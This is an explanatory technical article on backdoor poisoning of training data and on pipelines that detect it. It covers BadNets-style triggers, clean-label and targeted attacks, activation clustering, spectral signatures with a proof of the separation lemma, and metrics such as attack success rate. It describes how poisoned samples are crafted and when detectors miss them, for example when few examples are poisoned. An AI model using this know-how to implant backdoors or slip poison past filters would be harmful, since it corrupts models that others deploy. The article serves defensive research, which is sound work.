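# Detecting and removing poisoned training data: how backdoor defence pipelines are built and compared

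## What is a poisoned training set, and what must a defence achieve?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters some of the examples a machine-learning model learns from, changing what the trained model does without touching the model itself. A backdoor attack is a much-studied form of data poisoning in which the model learns to return an answer chosen by the attacker, called the target class, whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The trigger might be a small patch in an image or a phrase in a text, and the model behaves normally on inputs without it. Since 2018, researchers have been building defences that search a training set for poisoned examples and delete them before anyone trains the model that will be deployed.

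Attackers can poison training data because of how developers collect it. Modern models need far more examples than any organisation can check by hand, so developers take them from the web, from paid crowdworkers and from their own users. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that an outsider can sometimes poison a training set without breaking into any system, by putting corrupted files online and waiting for a data-harvesting program to collect them.

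### How a classifier learns

Most work on backdoors concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The training set consists of inputs paired with labels, such as a photograph and the label "stop sign". For each input, the model computes a probability for every class, and a loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the given label. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. It never checks whether a label is correct. Any pattern in the inputs that helps predict the labels will lower the loss, including one an attacker added.

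A neural network computes in layers. Layer $i$ takes the vector of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new one, $a_i = \phi(W_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$, where $W_i$ and $b_i$ are parameters set during training and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function. The vectors between input and output are called hidden activations, or latent representations. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations of these. The last hidden layer matters most for what follows, because the final step computes the class probabilities from that layer's vector alone. This vector is typically a few hundred to a few thousand numbers long, and it must contain whatever information determined the classification.

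### The stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They started with 8,612 images of American traffic signs and a network that sorted the signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They made copies of stop sign images with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom, labelled these copies as speed limits, and added them to the training set. The network trained on this set classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

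A developer who tested this network on held-out images would have seen almost nothing wrong, because those images do not carry the trigger. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs did fall from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a gain on warning signs offset part of that loss in the average. In the last convolutional layer, however, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Defences that examine activations depend on traces of this kind.

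In that experiment the attacker both supplied the data and ran the training, as a dishonest cloud provider might. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker doesn't need to control the training. It assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set and can only add a few examples. About 50 poisoned photographs among some 600,000 gave a face-recognition system a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. A small and nearly constant number of poisoned samples can also be enough for language models, whatever the size of the corpus, according to earlier work cited in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026).

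### Wrong labels, right labels and attacks without a trigger

The stop sign is an example of a dirty-label attack, in which the poisoned examples carry obviously wrong labels. The wrong labels make the attack strong but also rather easy to spot. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, hid 100 dirty-label examples among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the whole training set by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones. A random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. A person checking those 300 highest-loss images would notice the mislabelled ones.

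In a clean-label attack the poisoned images are correctly labelled, so inspecting the labels would not expose it. Simply adding the trigger to some images of the target class works poorly, because the network can already recognise what they show and learning the trigger does little to lower the loss. When Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class this way, the backdoor worked more than half of the time for only one of the ten classes. They then made the images harder for a network to recognise before adding the trigger, for example with small perturbations computed to raise another network's loss, while keeping them recognisable to a human. This makes the trigger the easiest clue to the label. With 75 such images, the backdoor worked more than half of the time for half of the classes.

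Some poisoning needs no trigger. *Untargeted* attackers want to make the model worse in general, which tends to show up in testing, while *targeted* attackers want one particular input misclassified (the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, 2025, draws the same distinction). In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) made a network misclassify a chosen test photograph, for example a fish as a dog. They imperceptibly altered a picture of a dog until its hidden activations nearly matched those of the fish. An honest annotator would still label the altered picture "dog". After they added this single picture to the training data and retrained the network's last layer, the network classified the fish as a dog. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 runs with different target photographs, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage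 points on average. When they retrained every layer, the attack took about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

To use a backdoor, the attacker must add the trigger to the input when the model is run, but can do this with almost any input. A targeted attack requires no change to the input, but it works only on the one input chosen in advance. The defences described here are mainly for backdoors, and many depend on the poisoned examples sharing a trigger.

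### Who controls what

*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual threat model, the assumptions about what each side can do. The attacker may alter up to half of the training set and may know the model architecture, the training algorithm and even the defences in use, but cannot influence the training itself. The defender receives the data afterwards and can look at every example, train as many models as the budget allows and read any activation inside them. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class, which examples are poisoned or whether there has been an attack at all.

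Many defences also assume that the defender has a small, trusted reference set of clean examples. For CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues allow between 250 and 2,000 images, which is too few to train a good classifier but enough to calibrate a detector. They suggest that defenders could take and label these photographs themselves. That may be harder for a company that buys in medical scans than for one that sorts pictures of birds.

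A defender who downloads a finished model cannot filter its training set. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) calls this the post-training setting, where the defender has only the model's parameters, and distinguishes it from the training-time setting, where the defender trains the model and holds the data.

### How to measure an attack and a defence

Suppose an attacker takes 500 CIFAR-10 training images from other classes, adds a trigger to each and relabels them "bird". The training set still has 50,000 images, but 5,500 are now labelled "bird". The test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 per class. With invented results for the model and the detector, the usual measures are as follows.

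| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate, whole dataset | poisoned examples as a share of all training examples | 500 of 50,000 = 1% |
| Poisoning rate, target class | poisoned examples as a share of those with the target label | 500 of 5,500 = 9.1% |
| Clean accuracy | share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly | 9,200 of 10,000 = 92% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger | 8,550 of 9,000 = 95% |
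| True positive rate (TPR) | share of poisoned examples that the detector flags | 425 of 500 = 85% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of clean examples that the detector flags by mistake | 990 of 49,500 = 2% |

Papers give the poisoning rate as a share of either one class or the whole dataset, and the two are often confused. Turner and colleagues report 6% poisoning, meaning 300 of the 5,000 images in one class, which is 0.6% of the dataset. The gap widens with the number of classes. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defence, notes that poisoning an entire class in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, affects only 1% of the data. A clean-label attacker can use only images from the target class, so they cannot poison more than 1% of that dataset. The rate within the class is the one that matters for a detector that examines one class at a time.

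ASR also depends on which test images are counted. The definition in the table excludes images that already belong to the target class, as do Turner and colleagues and Qi and colleagues. The formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes the whole test set. With ten equally large classes, a model without a backdoor would then have an ASR of about 10%, because it correctly classifies the images that belong to the target class.

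A good defence needs a high TPR and a low FPR, but these only describe the detector. The user cares about the model trained on the remaining data, which should have a low ASR and nearly the clean accuracy it would have had without an attack. Good detection rates do not guarantee such a model. In the example above, a TPR of 85% leaves 75 poisoned images in place, or 0.15% of the dataset. Turner and colleagues implanted a working backdoor with the same number when they reproduced the dirty-label attack of *BadNets* on CIFAR-10. Removing a clean example does less harm than missing a poisoned one, but there are more clean examples to get wrong. At an FPR of 2%, about 70% of the 1,415 images the detector removes are harmless. Whether losing them hurts the model depends on how many images are left and on whether the removed ones are rare cases that the model needed.

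### Before, during or after training

Researchers usually sort defences by when they intervene. Before training, a defender can look for poisoned examples and remove them. During training, the defender can change the learning procedure so that the model does not learn the backdoor. After training, the defender can examine the finished model for a backdoor and try to repair the model, for instance by pruning (deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs) or fine-tuning (training a little further on clean data). *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large software benchmark of attacks and defences, adds a fourth group that screens inputs while the model is in use. *TimeGuard* (2026), which studies models that forecast time series, uses the same four stages.

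The main method discussed below has four steps. The defender first trains a model on the untrusted data in the ordinary way, so the model also learns any backdoor. The defender then runs every training example through this first model and records the hidden activations, usually those of the last hidden layer. Next, a detector compares the activations of examples that share a label and flags those whose activations suggest that the model reached the label in a different way, and the defender removes them. Finally, the defender trains the final model from the remaining data. The method depends on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples of the same class lie apart in activation space.

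A pipeline that trains one model to clean the data for another does not fit neatly into the division of defences into before, during and after training, and the literature classifies such pipelines inconsistently. Wu and colleagues list activation clustering, the pipeline from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), with the defences before training in their text but with those after training in their table. Abad and colleagues put spectral signatures, a pipeline from the same period, under defences during training. Both pipelines act before the final model is trained. In the review by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of the defences work after training and 33% during it, while purely pre-training and hybrid methods make up less than 5%. The first two groups evidently include some defences that filter data before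 the final model is trained.

Repair after training is much more popular, but a defender might still filter the data and train twice for two reasons. The first is that repair can reduce accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues report that pruning alone could not remove a backdoor without a significant loss of performance, and that fine-tuning helps but can itself damage accuracy when the clean dataset is small. The second and more important reason is that a repair fixes one model, whereas a cleaned dataset can train any number of them. Qi and colleagues give the example of a defender who cleans the data with ResNet-18, a small image network that needs little compute, and then uses the result to train a vision transformer, which has an entirely different design. Many defences that act during training do not allow this, because they are tied to a particular training algorithm and often to the architectures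 for which their designers tuned them.

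## How did the first two complete pipelines work?

In 2018, two research teams published the first complete pipelines, activation clustering and spectral signatures. Both follow the four steps outlined above, and neither needs a clean reference set. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and tests whether one of them is poisoned. Spectral signatures gives every example an outlier score and discards the highest-scoring ones. Researchers still compare new attacks and defences with these two methods, which is why *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) uses the original 2018 versions rather than stronger successors.

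### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues, who devised activation clustering, reasoned that a backdoored network can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. It classifies an ordinary speed-limit sign by that sign's features, but it labels a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit because it detects stop-sign features together with the sticker. The vectors in the last hidden layer should therefore differ between the two inputs.

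They tried this on three datasets. The simplest was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They inverted a few pixels in the bottom-right corner of some images and labelled each one as the next digit, so a marked 3 became a "4" and a marked 9 became a "0". The second dataset contained images of traffic signs, cut from video taken by a moving car and sorted into five classes. On these they repeated the sticker attack from *BadNets*. The third contained film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to the end of some positive reviews and labelled them negative. The trained classifier then rated positive reviews as negative whenever the signature was there.

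After training, the pipeline ran every training example through the network and kept the vector from the last hidden layer. On MNIST, using this layer alone gave better detection than including earlier ones. The pipeline then grouped the vectors by class, which is the training-set label in the paper's text but the network's predicted class in its pseudocode. The two groupings hardly differ once a network has fitted its training data.

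Distances between points become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, so Chen and colleagues had to shorten the vectors before clustering them. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions along which the data vary independently of one another, and kept 10 components, though six or fourteen worked about equally well. ICA did better than the more common principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. This is probably because ICA favours directions in which the data do not form a single bell curve, and a small separate group of poisoned examples creates such a direction.

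The last step is 2-means clustering. The algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Chen and colleagues also tried three more elaborate clustering methods, but 2-means gave the best combination of speed and accuracy.

With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the procedure sorted 99.97% of the images correctly into poisoned and clean. The same clustering applied to the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, while a detector that flagged nothing would have been right about 90% of the time. The F1 score is more informative than accuracy here because it combines the share of flagged images that are poisoned with the share of poisoned images that are flagged. It was 99.96% for activations and 15.8% for pixels, and flagging half of the images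 at random would give about 17%. So at this poisoning rate, clustering the pixels was no better than guessing, and training the network had made the poisoned images distinguishable. When a third of each class was poisoned, clustering the pixels reached 90.8% accuracy.

Activation clustering made no mistakes on the traffic signs with 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned, and none on the film reviews at 10%. The test conditions made detection easier, because all the attacks were dirty-label with one fixed trigger and the poisoning rates were high. Every MNIST class was a target, so poisoning 10% of each class meant poisoning 10% of the whole dataset. The face-recognition attack described earlier needed about 50 photographs among some 600,000. Chen and colleagues could not test lower rates on the traffic signs because they failed to implant the backdoor when they poisoned 10% of the target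 class or less.

A more worrying possibility was that the two clusters might reflect a natural division within the class. To test this, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class, "7+", and poisoned it with marked 4s, 5s and 6s. The clustering still separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.9% accuracy, rather than splitting the 7s from the 9s or the poisoned 4s from the poisoned 6s. On the traffic signs, they used both stop signs and speed limits to poison the warning class, which ranges from pedestrian crossings to merging lanes. The clustering separated poisoned from clean signs perfectly.

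Chen and colleagues attribute this to what the network has to learn. Once 7s, 8s and 9s share a label, nothing in training rewards the network for telling them apart. But it must still distinguish an ordinary 4 from a 7+, and a 4 with a few inverted pixels still looks much like an ordinary 4. In a plot of the activations, the poisoned images lay close to the clean images of the digits they came from. This explanation depends on the poisoned examples coming from another class, so it gives no reason to expect the same result for clean-label attacks.

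### Which cluster is poisoned?

The 2-means algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a class with no poisoned examples. The defender therefore needs a rule for deciding whether to remove either cluster. Chen and colleagues compared three such rules.

The most reliable method was *exclusionary reclassification*. The defender trains a new model without the suspected cluster and uses it to classify the excluded examples. If these are correctly labelled, the new model should mostly assign them their given labels. If they are stop signs labelled "speed limit", it should mostly classify them as stop signs, since it was not trained on examples that pair the sticker with the wrong label. Let $l$ be the number of excluded examples that the new model assigns to their given label, and $p$ the number it assigns to the most common other class. The defender treats the cluster as poisoned if $l/p$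 is below a threshold, by default 1.

In tests on ten classes from the three datasets, this ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. The rule worked even for the poisoned speed-limit class, where the new model classified only 45% of the excluded images as stop signs. It also identifies the class the poisoned examples came from. Its disadvantage is that it requires training another model. It also assumes that poisoned examples are mislabelled. In a clean-label attack, the excluded images really do show the target class, so a new model might well classify them as labelled, and the rule would then treat them as clean.

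*Relative size* takes much less computation to check. More than 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones, so a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. A clean class tends to split more evenly. A defender who is confident that an attacker has poisoned at most 20% of any class can therefore flag every cluster below that size. But some clean classes also split unevenly. The clean 4s and the clean 7+ class both divided 70 to 30, while the warning signs, with 30% poison, divided 71 to 29, so no size limit can separate those cases. Tamang's version flags the smaller cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class, and it flagged nothing in a test on CIFAR-10 where poisoned images filled about half of the target class.

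The *silhouette score* measures how well two clusters describe the data. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the cluster analysis averages this score over all points. An average near 1 means the clusters are tight and far apart, and an average near 0 means they overlap. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its average score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

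Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11, and most poisoned ones scored between 0.13 and 0.33. But the poisoned 2s scored only 0.10, and the warning signs scored 0.09 with or without poison. Poisoning raised the score of most classes, so a defender with trusted data could measure each class's normal score and set a better threshold.

A person can also check the clusters directly. Chen and colleagues shrank the images in a cluster and arranged them in a mosaic, or averaged them into a single picture. The mosaic for one cluster labelled "speed limit" showed stop signs with a sticker. For the film reviews, they extracted the most typical words of each cluster. These included "bad" and "dull" for a cluster of 4,798 reviews, and "good", "fun" and a shortened form of the attacker's signature for the other cluster, of 479. Inspection takes minutes with ten classes but would be slow with thousands,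 and a mosaic would not reveal a trigger too faint to see.

### Repair by relabelling

A defender who has found the poisoned examples can delete them and retrain from scratch. For dirty-label attacks, Chen and colleagues propose a faster alternative, in which the defender relabels the poisoned examples with the class they came from and continues training the original model on them until it converges. The network then learns that a stop sign with a sticker is a stop sign. On MNIST, this took 14 epochs (passes through the training data) on the relabelled images alone, while training from scratch took 80 epochs on the full dataset. For a model whose training data was one-third poisoned, the error rate on a mixture of clean and triggered test images fell from 31–35%, depending on the digit, to at most 1.6%.

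Relabelling saves less than it seems to if the defender has used exclusionary reclassification, because that test already requires training a model without the suspected cluster. If the cluster contained all the poison, that model is clean. Relabelling also repairs only the first model, although the corrected dataset can be used to train others. It also requires the right source class, and if the poison came from several classes, a single new label would be wrong for many of the cluster's members.

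The method is included in the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, in the *art.defences.detector.poison* module, which also includes spectral signatures. Users can currently flag suspicious clusters by either their size or the distance between them, then apply exclusionary reclassification to those clusters and relabel what still looks poisoned.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also looked for a separate group within each class, but used tools from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are corrupt. The defender finds the one direction in which a class's activations vary most, rather than dividing the class into clusters. The assumption is that a backdoor will create that direction. The algorithm runs as follows.

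1. Train a network on the whole untrusted dataset.
2. Take one class, and collect the activation vectors $R(x_1), \dots, R(x_n)$ of its $n$ examples from a chosen layer.
3. Compute their average, $\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R(x_i)$.
4. Subtract the average from each vector and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $M$, with one row per example and one column per neuron.
5. Find the top right singular vector $v$ of $M$. This is the vector of length 1 for which $\|Mv\|^2$ is largest, or in other words the direction in which the examples are most spread out.
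6. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction.
7. Remove the $1.5\,\varepsilon$ examples with the highest scores, where $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.
8. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from random starting values on everything that remains.

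The algorithm doesn't test whether a class is poisoned. It removes the same number of examples from every class, and since at most a few classes are targets, nearly all of the removed examples are clean. Suppose an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class and the defender sets $\varepsilon$ to exactly 500. The algorithm then deletes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in all. Even if these include all 500 poisoned images, the other 7,000 are clean, which is a false positive rate of 14%.

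The defender must also supply $\varepsilon$, which in practice nobody knows. Too low a guess leaves poison in the training set, while too high a guess discards clean data unnecessarily. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox sets the expected share of poison to 33% by default and uses a multiplier of 1.5, which together correspond to removing almost half of every class.

### When does the poison stand out?

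Tran and colleagues back the method with a lemma about when the top singular vector exposes the poison. Let $D$ be the distribution of clean activations in a class and $W$ that of the poisoned ones, with means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$. From here on, $\varepsilon$ is a share rather than a number: a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class, less than half, comes from $W$ and the rest from $D$. Assume that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The lemma states that if

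$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then some threshold $t$ separates the groups along $v$, the direction of greatest variance in the whole class. Less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples lie further than $t$ from the overall mean, and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones lie closer. With 10% poison, a defender who removed everything beyond $t$ would catch more than 90% of the poisoned examples and lose fewer than 10% of the clean ones.

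The proof first shows that $v$ points roughly from one mean to the other. Write $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$. For any vector $u$ of length 1, let $\operatorname{Var}_D(u)$ and $\operatorname{Var}_W(u)$ be the variances of the clean and the poisoned group along $u$. The variance of the whole class along $u$ is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(u) = (1-\varepsilon)\operatorname{Var}_D(u) + \varepsilon\operatorname{Var}_W(u) + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\langle u,\Delta\rangle^2 .$$

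The first two terms come from the spread within each group and the third from the gap between the groups. Along the line joining the means, the gap alone contributes a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$. Since $v$ is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along $v$ must be at least as large. It is also at most $\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2$, because the spread within the groups adds no more than $\sigma^2$. Combining these two bounds gives

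$$\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2 \;\ge\; \|\Delta\|^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} \;\ge\; \frac{2}{3}\|\Delta\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{4\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The paper records only the weaker bound $2\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, but its derivation yields 4, and the next step needs it.

The two means are therefore at least $2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart along $v$. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group lies more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from its own mean. If the cut is $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from the clean mean, on the side of the poison, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples lie beyond it. The poisoned mean is at least $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ past the cut, so at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples fall short of it.

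The scores measure distance from the mean of the whole class, which lies slightly towards the poison, and correcting for this slightly increases the required distance. With the constant 6, the argument holds for $\varepsilon$ up to about 5%, and at 10% it needs a constant of about 7.4. How the required distance depends on $\varepsilon$ matters more than the constants, which Tran and colleagues describe as somewhat arbitrary.

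### Why rare poison is harder to find

With $\sigma = 1$, the lemma requires the means to be $\sqrt{6/0.1} \approx 7.7$ apart if 10% of the class is poisoned, and $\sqrt{6/0.01} \approx 24.5$ apart if 1% is. Making the poison a hundred times rarer multiplies the required distance by ten.

The reason is the third term of the variance formula above. Suppose the means are 10 apart. With 10% poison, the gap adds $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 100 = 9$ to the variance along the line between the means. This is far more than the clean examples' variance of at most 1, so $v$ has to point towards the poison. With 1% poison, the gap adds only 0.99. If clean birds differ that much in some other respect, such as whether they are flying or swimming, $v$ may follow that difference instead. The algorithm would then remove images of unusual birds and keep the poisoned ones, even though the poisoned images are as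 far from the clean ones as before.

On CIFAR-10, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that with about 64 to 256 poisoned images, a one-pixel backdoor worked and the method failed to remove it. Attackers have good reason to poison so few examples. In experiments with models that process program code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports backdoors that worked every time at a poisoning rate of 1%.

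The lemma also describes complete distributions, whereas a defender has a limited number of examples. Tran and colleagues prove a version for finite samples, with 10 in place of 6, that requires on the order of $d \log n / \varepsilon$ examples, where $d$ is the length of the activation vector and $n$ is the number of examples in the class. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hayase and colleagues, $d$ was 4,096 and each class had 5,000 clean images. Even at $\varepsilon = 10\%$, the formula gives several hundred thousand images per class. The theory helps explain why the method works, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a dataset of this size.

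Measurements by Tran and colleagues suggest that the condition is also stricter than necessary. They compared the activations of the bird class before and after adding aeroplanes with a trigger pixel. The three largest singular values, which measure the spread in the three widest directions, were 1,194, 1,116 and 968 for the clean birds and 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130 with the aeroplanes added. The two largest clean values barely changed but each moved down one place, which suggests that the poison had created a new direction, now the widest. The same happened when they added cars to the cat class. The values 1,017 and 892 moved to second and third place, at 1,031 and 914, below a new value of 1,884.

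Adding the aeroplanes also shifted the mean of the class by 6.19. If there were 500 of them among 5,500 images, as in a similar example the paper plots, the means of the aeroplanes and the clean birds were about 68 apart. The clean birds had a standard deviation of about 17 in their widest direction, so the lemma would require a distance of 137. The method still removed all but 7 of 500 poisoned images in such a run. The lemma relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which allows for the worst possible distribution, and these activations were evidently far from that.

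### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Tran and colleagues used a single coloured pixel or a small X or L as the trigger, all of which are easy to overlook. They added 250 or 500 images with the trigger from one class to the 5,000 images of another, and trained a ResNet, a common type of image network. They took the activations from a layer close to the output, where the method removed the most poison on average, although many of the later layers worked. The method did not find the poison when applied directly to the pixels. Simpler scores computed from the activations, such as the length of each vector or its projection onto a random direction, did not fully separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

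The table shows some of the runs. ASR here is the share of 1,000 source-class test images with the trigger added that the network assigned to the target class. The last column shows the same share for a network trained on clean data, which is the lowest value one could reasonably expect.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | ASR before removal | Poisoned images left | ASR after retraining | ASR with clean training data |
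|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

In most runs, the algorithm removed every poisoned image or all but a few. In the ResNet runs, the final ASR was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a clean network. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%, so losing thousands of clean images did no visible harm on CIFAR-10, where each class has many similar pictures. Such a loss might do more harm on a dataset with small or very varied classes.

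In the first row, the detector missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, a true positive rate of 77%, yet the ASR fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The missed images made up about 1.2% of the remaining birds, too few for the new network to learn the backdoor. This fits Hayase and colleagues' finding that a one-pixel attack stops working at around 64 images. With other triggers, a similar number of missed images could be enough, since the dirty-label attack that Turner and colleagues reproduced on the same dataset worked with 75.

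The runs with the weakest backdoors tended to leave the most poison behind. With 250 added images, 57 survived when the ASR before removal was 74.2%, 24 when it was 83.3%, 10 when it was 88.8% and none when it was 99.8%. This may be because a trigger the first model has only partly learned shifts its activations less. If so, the detector depends on the first model having learned the backdoor well. A partly learned backdoor may still be useful to an attacker, who can try again with another input.

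Tran and colleagues repeated the experiments with other random triggers and report similar results for every run in which the first network reached an ASR of roughly 90%. They make no such general statement about runs below that mark, which limits how much the results cover. The reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) appeared, point to a contradiction in the paper. It states early on that 250 poisoned images are enough for a successful attack, but later that attacks with this number did not meet its own 90% standard in its two main examples.

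The reviewers also objected that the experiments used only one dataset and network, and that natural subgroups within a class might confuse the method. In a class of mammals, for example, the direction of greatest variance might just separate bears, dogs and cats. The published paper includes experiments on both points. With VGG, an older type of image network, the method left at most 23 of 500 poisoned images, and the ASR again fell to about the level of a clean network. Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and added cars with a trigger to it. The method removed every poisoned car in all eight runs. When they instead added poisoned pets to the car class, at most six remained.

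These results agree with what Chen and colleagues found for the merged digits, probably for the same reason: once cats and dogs share a label, training does little to make a network tell them apart. But cats and dogs are similar, so the pets experiment is a mild test and only partly answers one reviewer's question about strongly divided classes and harmless outliers.

The reviewers' remaining objection was that nobody had tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it and tries to get around it. Activation clustering had not been tested this way either. Chen and colleagues argued that such an attacker would find it hard to craft images whose activations resemble the target class in a network that someone else will design and train. They saw no obvious way to do it but called for further work, and later attackers found ways to make poisoned and clean activations overlap.

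## What has to be decided at each stage of a pipeline?

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both measure each example and then decide which measurements are suspicious. Qi and colleagues define these two steps in general terms. A *characteristic function* $\phi(x, y; \theta)$ uses a model with parameters $\theta$ to convert an example $x$ with label $y$ into a measurement, usually a vector. A *decision function* $\xi$ takes the measurement and the label, and returns 1 to flag the example or 0 to keep it. In both of these 2018 methods, $\phi$ returns hidden activations, and the methods differ mainly in $\xi$.

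The defender wants to catch as much poison as possible without losing too much clean data:

$$\max_{\xi}\ \mathrm{TPR}(\phi,\tilde\theta,\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{FPR}(\phi,\tilde\theta,\xi)\le b,\qquad \tilde\theta=\mathcal{A}(\tilde D).$$

Here $\tilde D$ is the untrusted dataset, $\mathcal{A}$ is the ordinary training procedure, $\tilde\theta$ is the first model it produces, and $b$ is the FPR budget, the largest share of clean data the defender is willing to lose.

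No defender can solve this problem directly, because calculating either rate requires knowing which examples are poisoned. Practical detectors instead rely on quantities the defender can observe, such as the size of a cluster or the scores of trusted images. The formula also treats the first model as fixed. If that model's activations for poisoned and clean examples overlap, no choice of $\xi$ will separate the two groups. Qi and colleagues therefore propose that the defender also choose the training procedure. This cannot lower the best achievable TPR, because ordinary training remains an option.

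### The first model

Nobody will deploy the first model, so its accuracy matters less than how differently it responds to poisoned and clean examples. Its architecture can greatly affect that difference. Qi and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 dataset with an attack designed to reduce the difference, then plotted the target class's activations. The poisoned and clean examples were much further apart in a standard ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters, than in a small ResNet-20 with 270,000.

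Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, report an even larger effect for D-ST, a defence that sorts training images by how much their features change when the images are transformed. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with the *BadNets* attack. With a ResNet-18, D-ST caught 99.98% of the poisoned images, and the final model had an ASR of 0.01%. With a smaller network, it caught only 7.3%, and the ASR was 99.97%. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute this to the smaller network's inability to learn the ordinary task well enough during the sorting. Their method, HARVEY, trains the first model to learn the backdoor and little else, and it caught every poisoned image with both networks.

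Training settings also affect how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, measured the number needed to reach about half of a backdoor's maximum success. With a trigger covering 5% of the picture, three of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were enough. They then tuned hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the amount of noise added to the labels to make the network more resistant. The tuned settings raised the number to 16 but lowered clean accuracy from 89.3% to 86.5%.

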